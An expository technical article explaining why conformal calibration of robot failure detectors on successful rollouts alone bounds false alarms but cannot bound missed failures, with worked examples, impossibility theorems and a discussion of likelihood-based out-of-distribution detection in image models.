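# Why distribution-free calibration on successful robot runs cannot bound the rate of missed failures

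## How a failure detector is calibrated on successful runs, and what that guarantees

A learned robot policy is a program that turns a robot's observations, mostly camera images and joint positions, into actions. It learns to do this from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Such policies can push a chair under a table or fold a rope into a pretzel, but they also fail in ways their developers did not foresee. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists changes in an object's shape or position, in the lighting, and in the wording of an instruction among the causes. Developers therefore often run a second program, called a failure detector, that monitors the robot and can raise an alarm so that the robot stops or a person steps in.

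A failure detector needs a threshold for how suspicious the robot's behaviour must look before it raises an alarm. A popular way to set this threshold is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses ranked past data and bounds the error rate without assuming how the data are distributed. Robot developers usually calibrate on successful runs only, which limits how often the detector interrupts a robot that is working correctly but not how many failures it misses.

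### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

For example, a robot arm might pick objects from a warehouse shelf and drop them into a bin. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A rollout succeeds if the object lands in the bin within a time limit, such as thirty seconds. Otherwise it fails, perhaps because the arm knocks over the neighbouring box or closes its fingers without gripping the object.

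While the arm moves, the detector repeatedly computes a score that is higher when the run looks more suspicious. The score might measure how far the current camera image is from the images in earlier successful picks, or how widely the policy's candidate actions scatter. The detector raises an alarm when the score rises above a threshold. Scores at or below the threshold form the nominal score region.

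The detector makes a false alarm when it flags a successful pick and a miss when it never flags a failed one. Each error counts once per rollout, so a single alarm at any moment of a successful pick makes the entire pick a false alarm. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) defines the errors this way and turns them into rates. The false alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of failed rollouts that it never flags. Most robotics papers instead report the true negative rate (TNR), which is one minus the false alarm rate, and the true positive rate (TPR), which is one minus the miss rate.

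Papers differ slightly on what counts as catching a failure. Farid and colleagues require an alarm before the failure happens. Agia accepts an alarm at any point in a rollout that fails. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) counts a detection only if the score is above the threshold at or after the moment human annotators saw the failure begin. The same detector could get three different miss rates on the same recordings, so miss rates from different papers are only roughly comparable.

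Many papers summarize the two rates as balanced accuracy, the mean of TPR and TNR. Plain accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. If 95 of 100 picks succeed, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as that of a detector that flags everything. Balanced accuracy still doesn't show how many failures a detector misses, which has to be read from the TPR. A detector with a TPR of 0.60 and a TNR of 0.95 has a balanced accuracy of 0.775, and so does one with the two figures swapped, though the first misses 40% of failures and the second 5%.

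### Why developers calibrate on successes

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why it is often impractical to collect successful and failed picks and choose the threshold that best separates them. Producing failures on purpose endangers the robot and its surroundings. A robot in an open environment can also fail in too many ways for anyone to gather labelled examples of them all. For the shelf arm, someone would have to let it smash many jars, and the examples would still leave out any failure that nobody had thought of.

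Successful runs are easier to collect than failed ones. A developer normally tests a policy before deploying it, and Agia suggests keeping the successful test runs for calibration. Agia used 50 of them for each simulated task and 10 for a task on a real robot, and Römer and colleagues used the same numbers. These runs are called nominal rollouts, meaning successes under the conditions in which the developer gathered the calibration data. Setting the threshold from them alone is called one-class calibration.

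The guarantee depends on which successful runs are used for calibration. Agia discarded runs in which the robot finished the task but jittered on the way, because including them would make the detector treat jitter as normal and so become less sensitive. This was sensible, but it means the guarantee applies only to successes like the ones Agia kept. To save effort, Agia also tried calibrating on the human demonstrations used to train the policy. False alarms rose sharply, probably because a policy drifts into situations that don't appear in the demonstrations.

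### Setting the threshold

These detectors use split conformal prediction, so named because it uses separate data to build the score and to set the threshold. For the shelf arm, it works as follows.

1. Fix the score. If it involves a neural network, train that network on other data and then leave it alone.
2. Run the policy until it has completed n successful picks. For each pick, record only the highest score it reached at any moment.
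3. Sort these n numbers from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the level α, the false alarm rate you are willing to accept. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold q is the k-th smallest number. If k is larger than n, there is no such number and the threshold is infinite.
5. In deployment, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds q.

The highest score per rollout is the right thing to record for two reasons. First, scores within one rollout are not independent, because consecutive camera images closely resemble each other. Keeping one score per rollout gives n numbers from n separate rollouts. Second, an alarm goes off during a rollout exactly when its highest score exceeds q, so one comparison settles the whole rollout. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same maximum. Agia's score is a running total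 that can only grow, so its last value is also its highest. Some detectors change the threshold during the rollout, as *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) does, but they still derive it from successes.

Developers do not always follow step 1. Römer and colleagues trained one of their scores on the same rollouts they used for calibration. They note that their guarantee holds rigorously only if the two sets are disjoint, but report that reusing the rollouts worked well in practice.

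### Why the bound holds

Suppose the arm completes one more successful pick, with highest score S. Assume that the n calibration picks and this new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Independent picks under unchanged conditions satisfy this. Assume also, for the moment, that no two picks have the same highest score.

Rank all n + 1 scores together. Because the order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to occupy any of the n + 1 places. The detector flags the new pick only if S is greater than q. That happens exactly when at least k calibration scores lie below S, in other words when S occupies place k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such places, so

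probability of a false alarm = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where the inequality holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Ties do no harm, since a new score that merely equals the threshold sets off no alarm.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) give the general form of this proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* and stress how little it assumes. The scores may have any distribution, which is what "distribution-free" means, and they may come from a model that fits the data very poorly.

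The same procedure is also a test of the hypothesis that the new rollout comes from the same distribution as the calibration successes. The conformal p-value is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as large as S, all divided by n + 1, and the detector raises an alarm when this value is at most α. The alternative hypothesis is that the rollout comes from the distribution of failed rollouts. The test's power, the probability that it rejects when the alternative is true, is the detection rate. The argument above bounds the test's false rejection rate but not its power.

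### How many successes it takes

With n = 50 and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest of the fifty numbers, or the second largest. If the three highest calibration picks reached 6.8, 7.4 and 9.1, the detector raises an alarm when a pick goes above 7.4. A new successful pick sets it off with probability 2/51, about 3.9%.

The "+ 1" in the formula stands for the new pick. Without it, the threshold would be the 48th score, because 95% of 50 is 47.5, and the false alarm probability would be 3/51, or 5.9%, which is above the 5% target. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the uncorrected quantile and correctly calls its level approximate.

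Ten successes are too few for a 5% level. The formula calls for the score at rank 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, rounded up to 11, but there are only ten scores. It therefore returns an infinite threshold, which satisfies the guarantee because the detector never raises an alarm. The best finite threshold is the largest of the ten scores, which a new success exceeds with probability 1/11, so about 9.1% is the lowest level ten rollouts can support. Agia set thresholds at the 95th percentile for the real robot too, using ten calibration runs, so the ranking argument supports a false alarm rate of 9.1% there at best, not 5%. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over ten levels from 10% down to 1%. With ten rollouts, the formula in their appendix would give a finite threshold only at the 10% level.

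Calibrating at level α requires at least 1/α − 1 successes, which is 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. The surgical-robot study calibrated on exactly 19 successes at the 5% level, so its threshold is the largest of the 19 rollout maxima. A single success with an unusually high score therefore raises the threshold to that score.

### An average over calibration sets

The probability in the proof averages over the new pick and over the picks that set the threshold. A developer, though, calibrates once and then works with that one threshold. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a company that buys one expensive set of clean data and builds an outlier detector from it. The guarantee holds on average across companies with different data sets, but not necessarily for this company's own detector. Bates and colleagues found in experiments that a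 large fraction of users can end up with "unlucky" calibration data.

For independent rollouts, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the share of future successes a detector leaves unflagged varies with the calibration set and follows a Beta distribution. With 50 calibration successes and α = 0.05, the distribution is Beta(49, 2), whose mean is 49/51, the 96.1% from the ranking argument. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the conformal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set yields a detector that flags too many successes.

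The threshold is the second largest of the fifty scores, so a given detector's false alarm rate exceeds 5% exactly when at most one of the fifty calibration picks is among the highest-scoring 5% of all successful picks. The probability of that is 0.95⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹, so about 28% of developers who follow the recipe correctly will get a detector that exceeds the 5% limit, most of them by a little. The last column of the table shows how often the excess is large, for calibration sets of the sizes that robotics papers use.

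| Successes | Chosen level | Threshold | Average false alarm rate | Chance that one detector's own rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | largest score | 9.1% | 35% |
| 19 | 5% | largest score | 5.0% | 14% |
| 50 | 5% | second-largest score | 3.9% | 3% |

A developer who wants more certainty about the false alarm rate can calibrate at a stricter level than the target. With 50 successes, raising the threshold to the largest score cuts the chance that the false alarm rate exceeds 5% from 28% to 7.7%. With 59 successes, the same choice puts that chance just below 5%. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that such corrections generally lower power. For the shelf arm, a higher threshold can leave more failed picks undetected, and the calibration data don't show how many more.

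The guarantee assumes that new picks resemble the ones used for calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a two-armed robot's detector on successful runs, notes that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the surroundings or in operator behavior shift the data, so the guarantee does not strictly carry over to deployment. If the warehouse changes its lamps, the arm may still pick well while its scores rise, and the detector may then flag far more than 5% of successful picks. Those picks are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the calibration data, but they are not failures.

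### No failed rollout appears in the proof

The ranking argument bounds the probability of an alarm during a successful pick. It uses only n successful picks, one more successful pick, the assumption that their order carries no information, and a count of the places where the new pick's score could rank. None of these depends on how the arm fails or how often, so the miss rate can take any value under the same guarantee. Calibrating on more successful picks controls the false alarm rate more tightly but gives no information about the scores of failed picks.

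Römer and colleagues write that their bound measures how well the detector recognises successes "as such, not failures". They add that a matching bound for failures would require failure data, which they chose to do without. Agia likewise writes that calibrating on successes cannot guarantee that the detector catches failures unless the developer also calibrates on failures or makes assumptions about the distribution of unfamiliar situations.

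## A constructed monitor: one calibration set, any miss rate

The shelf arm's detector tests each pick with success as the null hypothesis and failure as the alternative. The test's power depends on the distribution of failed picks, and a developer who calibrates only on successes has no sample from that distribution. Simple arithmetic is enough to construct cases that share the same calibration successes, score and threshold but have miss rates of 9%, 74% and 100%.

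### The best test uses both distributions

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, derived the best test when both distributions are known exactly. Let f₀(z) and f₁(z) be the probability densities of a rollout z among successes and failures, respectively. Among all tests with false alarm rate α, the most powerful one raises an alarm when f₁(z)/f₀(z) exceeds a constant chosen to give that rate.

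Raising an alarm on rollout z adds f₀(z) to the false-alarm rate and f₁(z) to the detection rate. With a fixed limit on false alarms, the tester does best by starting with the rollouts that add the most detections per false alarm and continuing until the limit is reached.

One-class calibration gives no information about f₁, so developers who build detectors from successes alone assume something about it, often without saying so. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) identifies the usual assumption, which is that failures are spread evenly over the region where successes occur. The standard approach flags points where f₀ is low, which amounts to thresholding 1/f₀. This is the Neyman–Pearson ratio with f₁ replaced by a constant, so the approach is optimal if the assumption holds. When failures are far from evenly spread and still overlap with successes, such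 detectors "can perform arbitrarily poorly".

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, reached a parallel result for the more common use of conformal prediction, which is to give a range for an unknown quantity. The score that yields the smallest valid ranges is again an inverse density, because a smaller range corresponds to a more powerful test against the alternative in which the unknown quantity is spread evenly over its possible values.

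### One threshold, five kinds of failure

Suppose the highest score of a successful pick follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Five per cent of that distribution lies above 1.645, so a developer with plenty of calibration runs gets a threshold very close to 1.645. With only fifty runs, the threshold is the second-largest score, which averages about 1.85, and the detector misses somewhat more failures than calculated below. Suppose the highest score of a failed pick is also normally distributed with standard deviation 1, but has mean μ. The detector misses a failure when this score is at or below 1.645, which happens with probability Φ(1.645 − μ), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution below x.

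| Mean score of failed picks | Failures missed at a 5% false alarm rate (threshold 1.645) | Failures missed at a 20% false alarm rate (threshold 0.842) |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 9% | 2% |
| +2 | 36% | 12% |
| +1 | 74% | 44% |
| +0.5 | 87% | 63% |
| −1 | 99.6% | 97% |

The developer can't tell which row applies, because the calibration runs are all successes, and successes follow the same distribution in every row. With a shift of +3, the detector misses about 9% of failures. With a shift of +0.5, it misses 87%, not much better than the 95% it would miss by raising alarms at random on 5% of runs.

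The situation in the last row could plausibly arise on a real arm. If the score measures how widely the policy's candidate actions scatter, they may scatter less when the arm has settled on the wrong box than when it is working normally. The score then drops, and the detector catches four such failures in a thousand, fewer than random alarms would.

For an upward shift, the ratio f₁/f₀ is exp(μz − μ²/2), which rises with z, so no other rule using this score at the 5% level can improve on flagging high scores, as in the first four rows. For the downward shift, the ratio falls as z rises, so the best test flags scores below −1.645. It would catch 26% of these failures instead of 0.4%, but almost none of the other failures. A developer who is unsure of the direction could flag scores beyond ±1.96 at both ends. Detection would then be 17% for a shift of −1, but would fall from 64% to 52% for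 a shift of +2. Whether this is better depends on how often each kind of failure happens, which the developer can't learn from successful runs.

In *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) proved a similar dependence on distance for tests that judge a whole batch of inputs. As the batch grows, the power of their test tends to 1 if the unfamiliar distribution lies far enough from the familiar one, and stays at or below α if the two are too close. They also ran four detectors on an image classifier trained on handwritten digits. The detectors flagged between 64% and 76% of pictures of clothing, with false alarm rates of 4% to 6%. No one could have predicted those detection rates from the digits alone, and another set of unfamiliar pictures could give quite different ones.

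### A blind spot for any score

The same result holds even if the scores are not normally distributed. Any score and calibration set give a threshold q, and unless the detector flags everything, some rollouts score at or below q. If all the failures come from among those rollouts, the detector never raises an alarm on a failure, and the miss rate is 100%. The bound on false alarms still holds because it concerns only the successes, which have not changed.

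If a share m of failures comes from rollouts that score at or below q and the rest from rollouts that score above it, the miss rate is m. So one calibration set is compatible with any miss rate from 0 to 100%, provided the score can exceed q. The same construction works with a different score, although the monitor then misses different failures.

### Aren't failures different by definition?

A fair objection is that the construction above let the failure distribution use any rollout that scores below q, including successful ones, even though no pick can both succeed and fail. If the distribution could use only failed rollouts, perhaps failures would have to look different enough to catch.

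Failures differ from successes, but a developer who sees only successes can't tell how. To make this exact, suppose there are N possible rollouts, exactly half of them successes, and the developer doesn't know which half. No rollout is in both halves, so every failure differs from every success. The developer sees n different successes, picked at random, and then chooses a rule for raising alarms. A new success is equally likely to be any of the N/2 successes, and a new failure any of the N/2 failures. Because the guarantee must be distribution-free, the developer requires a false alarm rate of at most α whichever half is the successes.

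For a detector with a fixed score, it is easy to find a bad split, such as the one where the successes are the half of the runs with the highest scores. The threshold is one of the successes' scores, so it is above every failure's score, and the detector misses every failure.

The following argument covers any rule, including randomized rules, rules that don't use a threshold, and rules whose score the developer chose after looking at the n successes. It is not limited to scores that rank rollouts backwards, which nobody would knowingly use.

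1. Imagine that chance picks which half are the successes, with every split equally likely.
2. After the developer has seen n successes, N − n rollouts remain unseen. They consist of N/2 − n successes and all N/2 failures.
3. Every split that includes the n observed successes is still equally likely. An unseen success is therefore equally likely to be any of the N − n unseen rollouts, and so is a failure.
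4. The rule must then flag an unseen success and a failure with the same probability, averaged over the splits and over the successes the developer happened to see. Call this probability b. It is the average power of the rule.
5. A new success is one the developer has already seen with probability n/(N/2) = 2n/N, and an unseen one with probability 1 − 2n/N. Even if the rule never flags a rollout it has seen before, its average false alarm rate is (1 − 2n/N)·b.
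6. The false alarm rate is at most α on every split, so its average is at most α too. Hence (1 − 2n/N)·b ≤ α, which gives b ≤ α/(1 − 2n/N).
7. Some split must have power no higher than the average. For that split,

power ≤ α / (1 − 2n/N).

With n = 50, N = 1,000,000 and α = 5%, the fraction 2n/N is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.05/0.9999, or 5.0005%. So on some split the detector misses at least 94.9995% of failures. A device that ignores the robot and raises an alarm on a random 5% of picks detects 5% of failures on every split. With fifty successes, the guaranteed detection rate can therefore be at most 0.0005 percentage points higher than that device's.

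Bad splits are not rare, because the argument bounds the average power over all splits as well as the lowest. If power averages about 5%, then at most about one split in ten can have power of 50% or more. The same steps work if successes make up a share ρ of the possible rollouts instead of half, with n/(ρN) in place of 2n/N.

The argument is a special case of a theorem that Charles Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Lucien Le Cam. Tibshirani and colleagues use a version of it to show other limits of conformal prediction. The theorem covers tests of a set of null distributions against a set of alternatives. If a test has a false rejection rate of at most α on every null distribution, its worst-case power is at most α plus the smallest total variation distance between a mixture of nulls and a mixture of alternatives. (Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities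 that two distributions give to the same event.) In the model above, mixing over all splits makes the two cases identical except when a new success repeats one already seen. The distance is therefore 2n/N, and Kraft's bound is 5.01%, slightly looser than the bound from the direct argument.

Tibshirani and colleagues also show that switching from conformal prediction to another distribution-free method doesn't help. Any test that keeps its level for all exchangeable data is a permutation test, which compares the data with reshuffled copies of itself. If the test also ignores the order of the calibration runs, it amounts to conformal prediction with some score. The developer can then choose only the score, and can't tell from the successful runs which score would separate out the failures.

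### Collecting more successes

A natural response is to gather more data, and for a robot that mostly works, successes are cheap. In the model with a million rollouts at the 5% level, the bound moves like this:

| Different successes seen | Highest power that any rule can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0005% |
| 10,000 | 5.1% |
| 100,000 | 6.25% |
| 250,000 | 10% |
| 475,000 | 100% |

The jump in the last row comes from memorisation. A developer who has seen 475,000 of the 500,000 possible successes can flag every rollout not among them. This catches every failure, and the false alarm rate is 5% because 5% of successes are unseen.

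No robot developer will get near that point. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a pick, such as whether the object is a jar, whether it stands upright and whether the lamp is on, distinguish 1,048,576 kinds of pick. Forty such facts distinguish about a trillion, and a few seconds of camera images contain far more than forty. The difference between 50 successes and 50,000 is negligible compared with numbers this large.

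More successful runs make the false alarm rate more stable. In the normal example, they bring the threshold closer to 1.645, but at that threshold the detector may still miss 9% or 99.6% of failures, depending on how the failures score.

Unlabelled runs can help. Blanchard and colleagues suppose that the developer also has a sample of them, for instance from the arm's ordinary working days, in which an unknown share π are failures. The density of this mixture divided by f₀ equals (1 − π) + π·f₁/f₀. This ratio increases with f₁/f₀, so a threshold on it gives the same best test as Neyman and Pearson's ratio, without any labelled failures. Even failures that score like ordinary successes affect the unlabelled data, because they make its density around those scores higher than that of successes alone.

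This only works if the unlabelled successes follow the same distribution as the labelled ones. If the warehouse has changed its lamps in the meantime, the change will look like a new kind of failure. The error bound that Blanchard and colleagues prove also grows in proportion to 1/π, so a robot that fails once in a hundred runs needs far more data than one that fails once in five. The bound also only limits how much worse the detector is than the best one in a chosen family, which may itself miss many failures.

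### Accepting more false alarms

A developer could also lower the threshold and accept more interruptions. The last column of the table of shifts gives the miss rates at a 20% false alarm rate. At +1 the miss rate falls from 74% to 44%. At −1 it falls only from 99.6% to 97%, so the developer has quadrupled the false alarms and caught almost no additional failures. The developer can't tell from the successes which case applies, and so can't tell how many more failures the extra false alarms will help catch.

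Any rule can guarantee only slightly more power than random alarms at the same false-alarm rate. With a million rollouts and 50 successes, the guaranteed power can exceed α by at most 0.01% of α. To guarantee catching 95% of failures on every split, a detector would have to flag just under 95% of successes.

A detector that puts a threshold on a fixed score can't guarantee even that much. On the split where the failures are the lowest-scoring half, the detection rate is zero at α = 0.05, 0.2 and 0.9. For any α below 1, the threshold is one of the successes' scores, and every failure scores below it. The detector catches failures only at α = 1, where it flags every pick.

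### Power against particular failures

This argument concerns a guarantee that covers every possible failure at once. A particular detector may still be very good at catching particular failures. In the normal example, the detector catches 91% of failures at a shift of +3, so a developer with reason to think the arm's failures look like that can reasonably rely on it. That reason has to come from having watched the arm fail or from understanding how it works.

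The model of a million rollouts is arguably too pessimistic, since it treats every split as possible, even one that counts a smashed jar as a success. A developer who rules out some splits can prove a better bound on misses, but each exclusion is an assumption about failures, and the bound is only as good as those assumptions. Judging by the miss rates reported in later sections, the assumptions behind published robot detectors seem to hold up unevenly.

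A single detector can also be good at catching only a limited number of kinds of failure. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that the power of any test is almost flat except in a limited number of directions. Suppose a detector computes a hundred independent scores for each pick, all standard normal for successes, and each of a hundred kinds of failure raises a different score by 2. At the 5% level, a test of one score alone catches 64% of the failures that raise it. For any test at level α, Janssen's inequality implies that the squared differences between power and α, summed over all hundred kinds, come to at most α(1 − α)(e⁴ − 1), which is about 2.55 at the 5% level. Each kind of failure that the test catches at least 55% of the time adds at least 0.25 to this sum, so there can be at most ten such kinds, however the developer combines the scores.

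Janssen concludes that statisticians should find out which alternatives their tests favour and choose a test with likely alternatives in mind. For a robot, that means writing down which failures matter most before choosing a score.

### Bahadur and Savage on testing a mean

The best-known impossibility result of this type is older than Janssen's and concerns a simpler question. In *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, Bahadur and Savage (1956) asked whether n independent draws from a distribution can show that its mean isn't zero. They considered any class of distributions in which every mean is finite, every real number is the mean of some member, and every mixture of two members is also a member. If a test wrongly rejects a zero mean with probability at most α throughout such a class, it also rejects a zero mean with probability at most α for every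 member whose mean isn't zero.

The lecture notes *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* give a short proof that uses rare, extreme values. The standard normal distribution has mean 0. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being replaced by 1,000,000, the mean becomes 1. A sample of fifty has only about a 0.005% chance of containing that value, so any test based on fifty draws rejects almost equally often under the two distributions. Making the extreme value rarer and larger can shrink the difference in rejection rates as far as one likes. Chen (2023) points out in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that the sample can't effectively distinguish the two means even if someone knows that the mean must be one of them.

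The theorem doesn't apply directly to robots, because it concerns a property of a whole distribution, judged from many draws, while a failure detector judges one new rollout. Its conclusion is also stronger. No test of the mean has power above α against any alternative in the class, whereas a failure detector can have high power against many kinds of failure, but not against all of them. Both results go back to Kraft's theorem, which covers any two sets of distributions. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) describes it as giving the exact condition under which some test has a minimum power above its false rejection rate.

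The remedy is similar too. According to *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026), knowing a limit on one side of the data is enough. If the numbers can't be negative, for instance, we can compute a valid lower confidence bound for their mean. The counterpart for the shelf arm would be a known fact about failed picks, such as that at least nine in ten of them score above 2. At a threshold of 1.645, the miss rate would then be at most 10%.

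### Detectors that reduce a rollout to one number

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for detectors of unfamiliar inputs, extending a theorem by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath about image models. The proposition covers any detector that reduces an input to a single score, as long as different inputs can share the same score.

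Suppose that at every score, half the successful picks involve jars and half involve boxes. If the mix changes so that, at every score, a third involve jars and two-thirds boxes, the picks follow a new distribution but their scores are distributed as before. A detector that uses only the score must flag the new picks as often as the old ones, so its power equals its false alarm rate. Shifting the mix towards jars instead gives a third distribution, and the detector can't distinguish any of the three from the others.

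This is a weaker argument about missed failures than it looks, because in the construction of Jaziri and colleagues every input that is possible after the change was also possible before it. For the shelf arm, the new distributions would contain only successful picks, in new proportions. The objection that failures are different by definition is a good answer to the proposition, but it doesn't answer the argument with N rollouts, where successes and failures never overlap.

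Jaziri and colleagues recommend replacing the single score with many measurements. They use a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise step by step, and compare the noisy and cleaned-up pictures at each stage. When the familiar pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a classifier using these measurements correctly identified the kind of unfamiliar picture 71% of the time. The best single score reached 53%, and ten existing scores used together also reached 71%.

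The improvement didn't carry over to the simpler task of telling familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. There the researchers report an AUROC (the probability that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher score than a random familiar one) of 0.83 for the many measurements and 0.84 for the best single score. The classifier that did better at naming the kinds had also trained on labelled examples of each kind, which a robot developer who calibrates on successes alone doesn't have.

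## Image models that rated foreign pictures as normal

In one of the shelf arm's made-up cases, failed picks scored as less suspicious than successful ones, and the detector missed nearly all the failures. Researchers in image recognition ran into a real case of this in 2018, when generative models rated foreign pictures as normal. Generative models learn the distribution of a set of training pictures and can produce new ones like them. Some also compute a picture's likelihood, meaning how probable it is under the learned distribution. A low likelihood had seemed an obvious sign that a picture was foreign.

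### House numbers that beat the training pictures

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) with a model called Glow. Glow turns pictures into noise by reversible steps, so it can compute a picture's likelihood exactly. They trained one copy on small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and used it to score photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They trained another on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and used it to score handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives average scores in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely picture.

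| Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Foreign pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Each colour picture has 3,072 dimensions, so Glow gave the average house number a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher than the average new photograph of the kind it had trained on. The whole distribution of house numbers was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers did not cause the gap. A conformal threshold on these likelihoods would give a valid 5% false alarm rate on animals and vehicles, but would catch few house numbers, if any.

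The result held for two other types of generative model and for an average of five Glow models. In the reverse test, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to variance. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but house numbers vary less, so they sit in the middle of the CIFAR-10 distribution, where the density is high. Fading any picture towards grey also raised its likelihood. Something similar may happen when a robot arm stops moving, since its readings could lie well inside the range of a normal pick and vary less.

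Image generators have changed a great deal since these figures were published, but the problem remains. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that a score from the Diffusion Transformer, a much newer generator, can also fail badly at detecting foreign pictures.

### A bad model or a bad rule?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the models rated foreign pictures as normal because of estimation error. They assume that even unlimited draws from the true distribution of animal and vehicle photographs would never produce a picture of a house number. If so, the true likelihood of a house number is zero, a perfect model would flag every one, and flagging unlikely pictures is a sound rule. They admit that nobody can test this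 assumption.

A tiny error can make a model rate foreign pictures as more normal than familiar ones. Suppose there are a million familiar pictures, all equally likely, and 10,000 foreign ones that never occur. If a model moves 1% of the total probability from the familiar pictures to the foreign ones, each foreign picture has a probability of 1 in a million and each familiar picture has 0.99 in a million. Every foreign picture then rates as more normal than every familiar one, though the average log-likelihood of familiar pictures falls only from −13.816 to −13.826. With 100 foreign pictures instead of 10,000, moving 0.01% is enough. The model would then generate a foreign picture only about once in 10,000 attempts, so a developer who checked its output would probably never notice the error.

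Zhang and colleagues also showed that a standard model could have told the foreign pictures from the normal ones. PixelCNN++ trained only on clothing had an AUROC of 0.097 against digits, far worse than guessing. When they also trained it to give digits a low likelihood, the AUROC rose to 1.000, and the model fitted clothing almost as well as before. But this fix required training on digits, which is like needing examples of the failure in advance.

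The rival explanation is that the rule itself is wrong. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, base this explanation on how distributions with many dimensions behave. A normal distribution is densest at its centre, but with 3,072 dimensions almost every draw lands about 55 standard deviations from it, because there is far more volume at that distance. The region where draws land is called the typical set. A picture at the centre has a very high likelihood but would almost never be drawn.

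Their test therefore flags pictures whose likelihood is too high as well as too low. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number pictures and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. But a PixelCNN model trained on clothing gave pictures of letters (NotMNIST) almost the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of letter batches, even with 25 pictures in each. A robot also has only one rollout to judge, and the frames of that rollout can't serve as a batch because they are not independent.

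Zhang and colleagues reply that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but the typical set excludes it because it contains only sequences with about 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with all heads gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. So the typical set's small size and high total probability don't explain why all heads should count as foreign. Most people would still find 100 heads suspicious, but arguably because they have a two-headed coin in mind, which is an assumption about what else could have produced the sequence.

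On their account, the two-sided test works because it corrects the models' known mistake of rating some foreign pictures too highly. Part of the disagreement is about which distribution is meant. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote about the model's typical set, while later papers applied the idea to the true data distribution.

If familiar and foreign inputs can overlap, no test separates them without error, even with perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution. Complete records of a robot's picks don't overlap, because each finished pick either succeeded or failed. But a useful alarm has to come early, when the records can still overlap. Two picks can look identical for the first five seconds before one of them drops the jar, so no score computed from those five seconds can tell them apart.

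When familiar and foreign inputs overlap, a better model of the familiar data may even make a worse detector. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign values follow one with mean 2. The model that fits the familiar values best is centred on 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same suspicion score. A model centred far below zero detects foreign values better because its score rises steadily towards them. With photographs, they also found that detection steadily improved as they worsened a model of the familiar data by simplifying its estimate of how the measurements vary together.

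### A perfect model would not be enough

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit that holds even without estimation error. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs, and let φ be any function that turns an input into a single number, even one built with exact knowledge of P. Assume that, for some set of scores with positive probability under P, several inputs share each score. Then there is a distribution Q, different from P, such that every test based on φ flags inputs from Q exactly as often as it falsely flags inputs from P.

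The proof constructs Q.

1. At each of these scores, pick a group of inputs that makes up some but not all of the probability at that score.
2. Multiply the group's probability by a number λ between 0 and 1, then rescale so that the total probability at that score is the same as before.
3. The result is Q. It differs from P because the chosen groups have become rarer.
4. The scores have the same distribution under Q as under P. Any rule that looks only at the score therefore raises an alarm equally often under both.

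The shelf arm's earlier shift from jars to boxes is an example of this construction. The group is jars and λ = ½, so an even mix of jars and boxes becomes one-third jars.

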